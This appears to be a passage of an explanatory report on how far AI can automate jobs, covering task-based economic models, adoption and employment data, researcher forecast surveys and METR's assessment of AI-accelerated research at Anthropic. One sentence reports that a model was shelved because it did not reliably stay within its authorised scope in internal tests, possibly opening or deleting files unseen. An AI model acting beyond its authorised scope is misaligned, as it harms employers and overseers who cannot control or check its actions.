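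Kremer wanted to explain wage differences between countries. David Autor, a labour economist quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), applied Kremer's argument to automation. He argued that if machines make some steps cheaper or more reliable, the steps that people still do become more valuable. In an example from *The Turing Trap* (2022), AI might read mammograms better than a radiologist but be unable to do the job's other twenty-six tasks, such as comforting a worried patient. More accurate readings would make those other tasks more valuable.

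Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that a worker who hands one task to AI has more time for the rest. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* explains their model, in which the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it, and output is the product of those qualities. Someone with five tasks and a 40-hour week spends eight hours on each. If AI takes over one task, the other four get ten hours each and become 25 percent better. Together, these improvements multiply output by 2.44, so output would rise even if AI did its task only 41 percent as well as the worker had. The model probably exaggerates the benefit, since spending 25 percent longer on an email rarely makes it 25 percent better. But it shows how automating part of a job can raise a worker's output, and perhaps wages, instead of putting the worker out of a job.

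The same reasoning suggests that the last few tasks in a job could be automated suddenly. Spending $10 million to automate one task doesn't save a company the worker's whole salary if the worker still has 19 others to do, but it does if that task is the only one left. A reader commenting on the article concludes that workers in such jobs will become more and more valuable and then lose that value overnight.

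Jobs with few tasks are more vulnerable than AI exposure scores imply. One article argues that people should worry more about lorry drivers than about management consultants, because driving is most of a long-distance driver's job, while a consultant also analyses data, advises clients and coordinates a team. The argument applies mainly to drivers who carry freight between depots.

### Reorganising the work

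Weak links protect workers only if the company keeps doing the work the same way. The company can instead rearrange the steps so that AI does several in a row and a person checks only the final result.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes an "AI chain", in which AI does several steps in a row and a person checks the final result. For example, a data scientist defines a business question, finds data, analyses it, writes a report and presents the findings. AI could do the three middle steps, and the data scientist would then check the report. In the paper's model, checking takes the same effort however many steps come before it. A company may therefore give AI a step that a person would do better, because a person in the middle of the chain would have to check the earlier work and hand over the result.

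Suppose a person charges $100 for each of the three middle steps, AI costs $5 a step, and each check costs $30. If the work fails a check, a person has to redo everything that check covers. The table compares checking every step with checking only at the end of the chain.

| Chance that AI does each step correctly | Check every step | Check only the final result |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $165 | $191 |
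| 90% | $135 | $126 |
| 99% | $108 | $54 |

If AI gets each step right 80 percent of the time, the chain succeeds only about half the time, so one check isn't enough. At 99 percent, checking every step costs twice as much as checking once. Small improvements in AI may therefore have little effect until they make a longer chain worthwhile, after which costs can fall quickly.

This argument's weakness is its assumption that the final check takes no more work for a longer chain. If the AI used last year's sales figures by mistake, the report may still look fine, and the data scientist would have to go back to the source data to find the mistake. Long chains work best where the final result shows whether the earlier steps were right, as when a program passes good tests.

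Some evidence suggests that companies already use AI this way. Demirer and colleagues combined ratings of AI exposure with data on how people use Claude, and used a language model and descriptions of business processes to put the tasks in order. Tasks that people give to AI follow one another more often than they would by chance. The same kind of task is also more likely to go to AI when the tasks next to it do, and AI does less of the work where exposed tasks are scattered. These are correlations, though, and neighbouring tasks may go to AI together because they are similar.

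### Responsibility, preference and trust

Some jobs still need a person to take responsibility for the work, as engineers do when they sign a design. This requirement gives those jobs only limited protection. A lawyer may still have to answer for a contract, but Richmond points out that if each lawyer can handle many more contracts and demand doesn't rise much, law firms will need fewer lawyers. A company can also take responsibility for an AI's work, as robotaxi companies do when they insure their cars.

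Richmond says that AI may already be able to do almost all the tasks of an online customer service representative, but many customers would still rather talk to a human. Better AI could change the minds of customers who only want a human because chatbots have been unhelpful, but probably not those who want to complain to someone who can feel sorry for them. Richmond leaves this general preference for humans out of the estimate of which jobs need a person, and notes that even the value people place on human teachers and carers could change.

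Trust matters most when an agent works without supervision, because it can do damage while producing an acceptable result. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The p in the break-even formula doesn't cover this risk, since a reviewer who reads a finished report can't see which files the agent opened or deleted while writing it. An employer can restrict the agent's access, but that also limits the work it can do.

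### Acemoglu's five percent

Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, has tried to estimate how much work employers will automate once they take costs into account. He multiplies the share of work that AI could do by the share of that work that is worth automating within ten years:

20% × 25% = 5%

The 20 percent consists of fairly simple office and cognitive tasks. Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Acemoglu expects this to raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from the same labour and capital, by about 0.55 percent over ten years.

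The estimate is of adoption, measured in tasks. It could be right even if AI were able to do seventy percent of jobs, because employers might automate only a small part of what AI could do. Since it counts tasks, the five percent could be a small part of everyone's job or the whole of a few people's jobs, as in the even and split economies.

The most serious criticism is that both inputs are older than today's agents. According to *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, the 20 percent comes from Eloundou's 2023 ratings, and the other factor, 23 percent, comes from a 2024 paper by Svanberg and colleagues. That paper studied computer vision, so it shows whether installing a camera system to inspect products was worthwhile, but not whether asking an agent to write a report is. If AI could now do half of all work, the answer would be 12.5 percent if a quarter of that work were worth automating, and 25 percent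 if half were.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* also objects that the paper claims to cover all of AI's effects on the economy but leaves out the most important ones it could have. *AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's productivity estimate with a higher one from Anthropic and finds that both use nearly the same figure for the share of tasks AI can do. The whole difference comes from the figure for time saved on each task, which Acemoglu based on controlled experiments. A bigger time saving per task would raise his productivity estimate without changing the 5 percent, although in practice it would also make more tasks worth automating.

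In a 2026 essay, Acemoglu accepted that models had improved faster than he expected but kept his estimate, according to Inc. Russia. He sees few ready-made applications that change how companies work, and no sign of AI in productivity statistics. He also points out that the first central power stations opened in New York and London in 1881, but only half of factories and homes used electricity by the 1920s. Employers may be slow to adopt AI even if it can do much more than he assumed. But the comparison with electricity may be too pessimistic, because a company doesn't have to rewire its factory to use an agent that operates existing software.

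IBTimes UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace about 9 percent of American workers over a decade, up from an earlier estimate of 6 to 7 percent, and that many of them may find other jobs. Rai, in *AI adoption could put 24 million knowledge-worker jobs at risk*, describes a JP Morgan scenario in which half of companies' spending on AI replaces workers at half the cost. The estimate of 24 million jobs at risk follows from those assumptions, so it isn't evidence that AI can do that many people's jobs.

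### How many companies use AI

The U.S. Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026), reports that the share answering yes rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. The survey counts a firm as a user whether one employee drafts emails with a chatbot or AI agents run a whole department.

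Measures of how much work involves AI are much lower. Rai cites a JP Morgan figure that people use AI in about 6 percent of American work hours, although nearly two thirds of tasks are exposed to it. According to Mynavi News (2026), a Google survey found that AI use in ordinary jobs was 21 percent and that less than 10 percent of tasks were fully automated.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. These figures come from managers' own reports, and most companies can't easily tell what their profit would have been without AI. Competition may also force companies to pass savings from agents on to customers, or the agents may be too new to have recovered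 their installation costs.

These surveys are weak evidence about what AI can do, because they don't show why a company isn't using it for a task. High use wouldn't show that AI can do whole jobs either, since a company can use AI in every department and still need all its staff.

### Young workers

The best-known evidence that AI is already affecting employment comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford. They use records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to compare employment in occupations with different levels of AI exposure. In an August 2026 update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", they found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations was 19 percent below that of their peers.

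Payroll records are better than surveys here because they show whom employers are paying. The researchers can also compare workers within the same company, so a company's general troubles can't explain the whole gap. One plausible explanation is that junior staff do more of the well-defined tasks that AI is good at, while experienced colleagues do more of the work that depends on judgment. Companies can also respond by hiring fewer graduates, which is easier than dismissing people. IBTimes UK reports that Goldman Sachs also found weaker hiring in software publishing, advertising and call centres, and particular pressure on junior staff, but only a limited effect on hiring across the economy.

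The main alternative explanation is that interest rates were rising and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic, just as chatbots spread. Junior programmers would probably have had a harder time finding work even without ChatGPT. Comparisons within a company only partly solve this problem, because a company that is saving money may stop hiring juniors before it cuts other positions.

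Other data also count against a large effect. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours. The study predates capable agents, and Danish employers may have behaved differently from American ones. In the United States, unemployment has risen more among workers whose jobs Richmond expects to change less. OpenAI warns that this doesn't rule out an effect, which might appear first in hiring, wages or entry-level openings. People who can't find a first job as a programmer may also take one in a shop, and so not count as unemployed.

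Companies may hire fewer people when AI makes their other workers more productive without being able to do anyone's whole job. So even if AI caused the entire 19 percent gap, that wouldn't mean AI can do 19 percent of these young people's jobs.

### Job cuts that employers attribute to AI

The consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the job cuts American employers announce and the reasons they give. IBTimes UK reports that employers attributed 120,136 planned cuts to AI between January and September 2026, about 21 percent of the total. Those AI-attributed cuts equal less than 0.1 percent of American jobs. In September, employers attributed 3,961 cuts to AI, or 9 percent of that month's total, so the share varies widely from month to month.

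These figures count announced cuts, some of which may never happen. They also depend on what employers choose to say. A company may find it easier to tell investors that AI has made staff unnecessary than that sales are falling, or it may cut staff to help pay for computing. But a company that quietly leaves vacancies unfilled because of AI won't appear in the figures.

A job cut doesn't show that AI can do the job, since the remaining staff may have to take on whatever it can't do. The evidence would be much stronger if a company stopped employing people in an occupation, kept up the same quality of work for a year or more, and didn't rehire anyone or pass the work to a contractor. The announcements of job cuts don't include this information.

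## Forecasts of when most jobs could be automated

Published forecasts of when AI will be able to do most human work range from 2027 to the end of the century. Much of the disagreement comes from whether a forecast covers office work or every occupation, and whether it is about what AI could do or what employers will use it for. Several forecasts also depend on conditions that news reports tend to leave out.

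### What each forecast covers

AI Impacts runs the largest surveys of AI researchers. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the latest survey, respondents gave a 50 percent chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They gave the same chance for the automation of every occupation by 2098.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts from a panel of experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050. In late July 2026, the forecast for the "first general AI system" on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, was October 2032.

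The forecasts with the earliest dates are for office work. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They belong to the AI Futures Project, a small group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said in February 2026 that AI would automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months, or by August 2027 at the latest. He later clarified that he meant tasks, not jobs, which is a much weaker forecast than the one that made headlines.

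Forecasts of adoption are harder to compare because each counts something different. Estrada (2026), in *McKinsey*, reports the consultancy's estimate that automation could take over half of American work hours by 2035 and that roughly 11 million workers may need new occupations. IBTimes Australia's *What Jobs Will AI Replace the Most in 2027?* cites a World Economic Forum projection that technology and other changes could displace 92 million jobs worldwide by 2030 and create 170 million. In the JP Morgan scenario, 24 million jobs are at risk over five years, which Rai reports is about 1.3 percent of the world's knowledge workers each year.

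| Forecast | What it covers | Capability or adoption | Date | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman, February 2026 | Most white-collar tasks | Unclear | By August 2027 | None stated |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | All white-collar work | Capability | 35–65% chance before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A set of tests, one of which needs a robot | Capability | October 2032 | None |
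| AI Impacts, answered December 2024 | Every task | Capability | 50% chance by 2042 | Science continues without major disruption |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Every mainly non-physical occupation | Capability | Median 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, answered December 2024 | Every occupation | Capability | 50% chance by 2098 | None stated |
| World Economic Forum | 92 million jobs displaced worldwide | Adoption | 2030 | Includes causes other than AI |
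| JP Morgan, 2026 | 24 million knowledge jobs at risk | Adoption | Within five years | Half of companies' AI spending replaces workers, at half the cost |
| McKinsey, 2026 | Half of American work hours | Adoption | 2035 | An estimate of what could happen |

None of these forecasts gives a date for AI that could do seventy percent of jobs. The AI Impacts dates are for a stricter standard, since they require machines to do every task or occupation, including the most difficult. The forecasts for office work use a looser standard, because office work is less than seventy percent of employment. Acemoglu's estimate that employers will automate 5 percent of tasks within ten years could be right even if the earliest forecast of capability is also right.

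### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that the organisation has kept nearly all its questions the same since 2016. Changes in the answers should therefore mostly reflect changes in researchers' opinions or in who responded.

| Survey | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | Gap |
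|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

In 2016, researchers thought machines that could do every task were 45 years away. In 2024, they thought such machines were 18 years away. Their forecasts changed most between 2022 and 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT.

The averages also don't show how uncertain the forecasters are. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports 2,778 researchers' answers to the 2023 survey, gives a 10 percent chance of machines that can do every task by 2027. Although the survey's central date was 2047, its respondents saw some chance of the early arrival that the AI Futures Project now considers fairly likely.

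For the latest survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading journals and conferences. About 10 percent replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. The low response rate would matter most if people with strong views about the future of AI were more likely to reply. In 2023, AI Impacts checked for such differences and found that most groups had responded at similar rates.

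A more serious problem is that researchers at the leading AI companies, who use the newest models first, are probably underrepresented because their employers now publish less. The answers also date from December 2024, before agents could work alone for hours on a programming problem, although AI Impacts published them in September 2026. The 2042 date is therefore better evidence of what academic researchers thought in 2024 than of what they think now.

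### Why the answers are 56 years apart

The researchers surveyed by AI Impacts expected the automation of all occupations more than half a century after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should seemingly be able to do every occupation. Respondents were told to think about feasibility, not adoption, so slow employers and protective laws shouldn't explain the delay. Portfolio reports that the survey's organisers don't know why the gap is so large, though they think differences in definitions and wording may contribute.

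This is a framing effect, in which people answer nearly the same question differently depending on how it is worded. The word "task" may bring to mind something short and well defined, like a benchmark question, while "occupation" may bring to mind a surgeon with a worried patient or a teacher with a restless class. AI Impacts also asks about several specific occupations before asking about all of them, which encourages respondents to think of difficult cases. A respondent who can imagine one occupation that won't be automated for a century will give a very late date for all of them.

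Another difference is that only the question about tasks tells respondents to assume that science will continue without major disruption. Someone who fears a war or a ban on AI research would have reason to give a later date for occupations, but they would have to think such a disruption very likely to add 56 years.

The form of the answer also affects forecasts. AI Impacts asks some people for the year by which an event has a 50 percent chance of happening, and others for the chance that it will happen within a given number of years. The people who estimate chances tend to give answers that imply later dates.

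Researchers evidently don't have a stable date in mind when they answer surveys. The gap between 2042 and 2098 is probably more useful as a measure of their uncertainty than either date is as a forecast.

Forecasts for single jobs avoid some of this trouble because respondents can picture the work. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, by AI Impacts and its co-authors, reports the 2016 survey's central dates as 2027 for driving a truck, 2031 for working in retail and 2053 for working as a surgeon. All three are more than 80 years earlier than the survey's date for the automation of every occupation. If researchers meant both sets of answers, they expected machines to take over many ordinary jobs fairly soon and a few unusual ones extremely late. In that case, machines would be able to do seventy percent of jobs long before they could do all of them.

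### A panel, a website and a small poll

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026 when AGI would arrive. Its definition is demanding, since AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median superforecaster gave 2047, and the median expert gave 2050.

Reports of the 2050 date often omit the condition that AGI arrives before 2100. The panel's median estimate of the chance of that happening was 80 percent. If we combine the two figures, the chance of AGI by 2050 is:

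0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

The unconditional chance reaches 50 percent in the year when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent (0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625), which must be later than 2050. This calculation is approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

Metaculus uses a list of tests instead of occupations. To count as the first general AI system, a machine has to pass a long Turing test, answer exam questions, write code and assemble a model car from its instructions, which requires some control of a robot. But a machine could pass all these tests and still be unable to hold a job. A second Metaculus question, on "weakly general" AI, has no robot test, and its forecast date was August 2028.

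Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers in October 2026 when AGI would arrive. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22 percent said it already exists, and another 44 percent expected it within five years. But 52 percent thought that reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. With so few respondents, the margin of error is up to about 10 percentage points.

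### The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027

News reports have changed what the AI Futures Project predicted. Jauns.lv's *2027 год может стать поворотным моментом на рынке труда*, a Latvian news article that cites Forbes, describes the 35 to 65 percent forecast as a forecast of AI that can automate most office tasks. The original wording is "all white-collar work", which is far more demanding. Someone who thinks AI is already close to doing most office tasks could accept the news version but reject the original.

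Lifland and colleagues expect two milestones in sequence. An AI company reaches the first when it would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best researchers without any AI. All the forecasters now think this will probably happen in 2027. The second is AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks and could automate white-collar work. The sequence depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems that do research build better ones.

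The forecasters assume that nobody deliberately slows development substantially. This assumption may not hold, since OpenAI paused some of its training in September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a call by Anthropic's chief executive for the industry to slow down, but Donald Trump and the head of the chip maker Nvidia opposed it. If companies did slow down and AI missed the 2027 date, that wouldn't show that the forecast was wrong.

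The group used several methods to date the first milestone. One extends the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its ability to choose promising experiments, and gives July or September 2027. Another extends the productivity gains that staff at AI companies report, and gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to futures that match the latest evidence, gives February 2027. These dates are close together, but most of the methods rely on data from Anthropic or on an outside assessment of Anthropic, so an error in that evidence would affect nearly all of them.

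The forecasters also admit that they published quickly and may have made mistakes. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of the speed-up they now believe AI is causing below 4 percent. They have several ideas about why the model was wrong but have reached no firm conclusion.

MIT Sloan's *How will AI automation hit* describes research suggesting a more gradual change, because AI has been improving broadly across many workplace tasks, not in sudden jumps. This is good evidence about the models so far, but it can't rule out a jump if AI starts to do most AI research.

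### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The AI Futures Project moved its dates mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data on models, computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees.

Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index measures progress by combining many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, the score of Anthropic's models has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The calculation includes models that Anthropic hasn't released, and thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration is much harder to see in the public models alone.

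METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, didn't cause the change. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the part due to AI is then:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

Without the other causes, AI would be progressing about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues put this figure into their model, and it is about five months ahead of their original *AI 2027* scenario.

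### What it would take to double the pace

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling progress requires much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

AI improves because companies use more computing power and because researchers find ways to get more out of it. Let c be the growth rate of training compute and s the growth rate of the improvements that researchers find. Total progress is s + c. If total progress doubles and c stays the same, the researchers' part has to rise to:

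2(s + c) − c = 2s + c

Researchers have to find improvements 2 + c/s times as fast as before, where s is how much research used to contribute and c is how much computing did. The factor is 3 if the two contributed equally, and 2.5 if computing contributed half as much as research. Cotra widens this to a range of two to three because the size of the speed-up is uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and AI assistance doesn't give them more of it. Cotra assumes that labour L and experiments E matter equally:

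Research progress ∝ L^½ × E^½

A company needs k² times as much labour to make progress k times as fast with the same experiments, so going two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. The easiest ideas also run out faster, so Cotra's best guess is that researchers would now have to work about ten times as fast.

That is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls, but METR considers those polls very weak evidence. Cotra's number also depends on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour had an exponent of two thirds instead of a half, the range of four to nine would fall to about three to five.

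If AI is giving researchers such a large boost, the next models should arrive sooner and give them a larger one. Cotra calculates that extending this process would lead to superintelligence within a year. The process would slow if experiments became the main limit or if good ideas became much harder to find. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months. However, its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it is not confident in the result.

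### How far the assessment can be trusted

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. An estimate of 1.1 would give little reason to change any forecast.

The lower figure for the whole industry suggests that Anthropic was partly catching up. Naam makes this argument, and METR accepts that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is. If AI caused 80 percent of the speed-up across the industry, its contribution would be a factor of about 1.3 (1 + 0.8 × 0.4), not 1.7. Naam also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration.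 This doesn't necessarily contradict METR, because a company can spend more on staff, data and experiments as well as on training.

The index consists mostly of well-specified tasks that a computer or a person can easily check. Models are weakest at work that is harder to define, and such work is much of what keeps people in their jobs. METR also says it might have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates have risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful new models were in practice.

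Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the company removed most of what had persuaded METR's researchers. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said the removed details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. METR takes no payment from AI companies, which makes its judgment more credible, but it accepts access to their models.

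In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. KSL reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration.

Naam compares the fast forecasts with records of real work. He estimates that, at an 80 percent success rate, agents can do research tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Benchmarks suggest they could do tasks 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimates that the length of task AI can do doubles about every four months. At that pace, AI would close the 33-fold gap in about five doublings, or 20 months. Naam's claim that the length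 of real tasks agents can do is growing far more slowly is a bigger problem for the fast forecasts. If he is right, agents will need much longer than 20 months to do at work what benchmarks suggest they can do today.

Both kinds of evidence have flaws, since Naam's depends on how AI companies record unsuccessful tasks and METR's depends on documents the public can't see. A moderate conclusion is that AI is speeding up AI research by an uncertain amount, which may be much smaller for untidy work than for work that is easy to check. That is a good reason to take a date of 2027 or 2028 for office work seriously, but not to plan on it.

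### Whether faster AI research would speed up physical work

An AI that could automate all white-collar work in 2027 would still have to learn a lot of physical work before it could do seventy percent of jobs. People disagree about how much a speedup in AI research would help with this.

Suppose developing a robot for a new job takes S months of software work and F months of other work, such as building hardware, testing it in real workplaces and getting approval. If AI makes the software work k times as fast, the total time is:

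T = S ÷ k + F

A robot that needs 24 months of software work and 12 months of other work takes 36 months in total. Doing the software work twice as fast cuts the total to 24 months, and doing it ten times as fast cuts it to 14.4. However fast the software work gets, the total can't fall below 12 months. The dispute is largely about how long the other work takes in each field, and whether AI can shorten that too.

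The optimists' best evidence comes from robotics. People operating RoboDojo's robots by remote control completed every task, so better software alone could greatly increase what existing arms can do. Progress in general models also seems to carry over to robots, since Apple's researchers more than doubled their success rate on one set of simulated tasks only by using a newer version of Claude, without collecting new robot data. If AI research produces better general models twice as fast, robots should benefit.

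Better reasoning doesn't give a robot's gripper a sense of touch, and companies would still need to test a robot thousands of times to prove that it is reliable. Hinchcliffe expects AI to affect office work first and a wave of humanoid robots to follow.

In driving, AI research could help cars understand a firefighter's signals or a street with broken traffic lights, and simulation lets developers practise such scenes without waiting for them to happen. Evidence about death rates accumulates much more slowly. At Waymo's pace in the spring of 2026, about 4 million miles a week, driving the 8.8 billion miles needed for a precise estimate would take about 42 years. A fleet ten times as large would take just over four years. Frequent software updates could make the problem worse, because miles driven with an old version are weaker evidence about a new one.

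Companies do not have to wait for that much evidence, and Waymo hasn't. But other delays have little to do with software. Aurora blamed hardware for its slow production in October, and faster AI research at Anthropic would not have supplied the missing parts.

Engineering is somewhere in between. Agents can revise a design and run a simulation in minutes, so faster progress in AI should quickly improve flowsheets, circuit boards and drawings. Testing whether a reactor cracks after five years is harder to speed up. Engineers can shorten some tests by raising the temperature or the load, but then they have to assume that the material will fail in the same way as it would in normal use. AI might need fewer tests by choosing better ones, but it can't observe a failure that hasn't happened yet. Someone also still has to approve the design.

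AI could also help to build the machines it needs by designing cheaper motors, planning factories and telling workers how to assemble the parts. This is the main argument that F would shrink too, but so far there is little evidence of it on a large scale. Even with perfect plans, a company still has to buy equipment, pour concrete and wait for suppliers.

The threshold is about what AI can do, so it doesn't depend on how quickly factories can build millions of robots. Faster AI research could therefore bring the threshold much closer without much affecting manual employment for years.

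### How accurate past forecasts have been

In 1965, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He was wrong by decades, which is a reason to be cautious about forecasts that give a date now.

More recent forecasts about software have tended to predict slower progress than occurred. The researchers in the 2016 survey expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, and ChatGPT was writing passable ones by the end of 2022. In the 2023 survey, respondents gave at least a 50 percent chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment website from scratch and download and fine-tune a language model by itself. Coding agents can probably already do both. Cotra also raised her forecasts for software within two months of making them.

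Forecasts about driverless cars have been too optimistic. In April 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. In November 2026, Texas listed 1,507 driverless Teslas. Examples like this can't prove a general rule, but they fit the idea that automating physical work takes longer than a good demonstration suggests.

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Its 2025 scenario had AI taking over AI research in 2027. By the start of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its leaders, had a median forecast of late 2029 for AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that he had moved it to mid-2028, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only a small change in August, and three months later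 the group's forecast was back to 2027. The forecasters are right to respond to evidence, but their next update could easily move the date by another year.

Surveys of researchers have moved less erratically. In Müller and Bostrom's 2012 and 2013 poll of experts, the median date for a 50% chance of machines that could do most human professions fell between 2040 and 2050. The latest AI Impacts date is in the same range, but for the much harder standard of doing every task. That date has become earlier in each new survey. If researchers had been using all the available evidence, their revisions should have gone in both directions. Three revisions in a row towards an earlier date suggest that they have been adjusting too slowly, though with only four surveys this could be chance.

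In 2016, researchers forecast that truck driving could be automated by about 2027, a date that is now close. The forecast may turn out to be about right for carrying freight between depots on familiar Texan highways, but it was almost certainly too optimistic for everything a truck driver does, in any weather and anywhere in the country.
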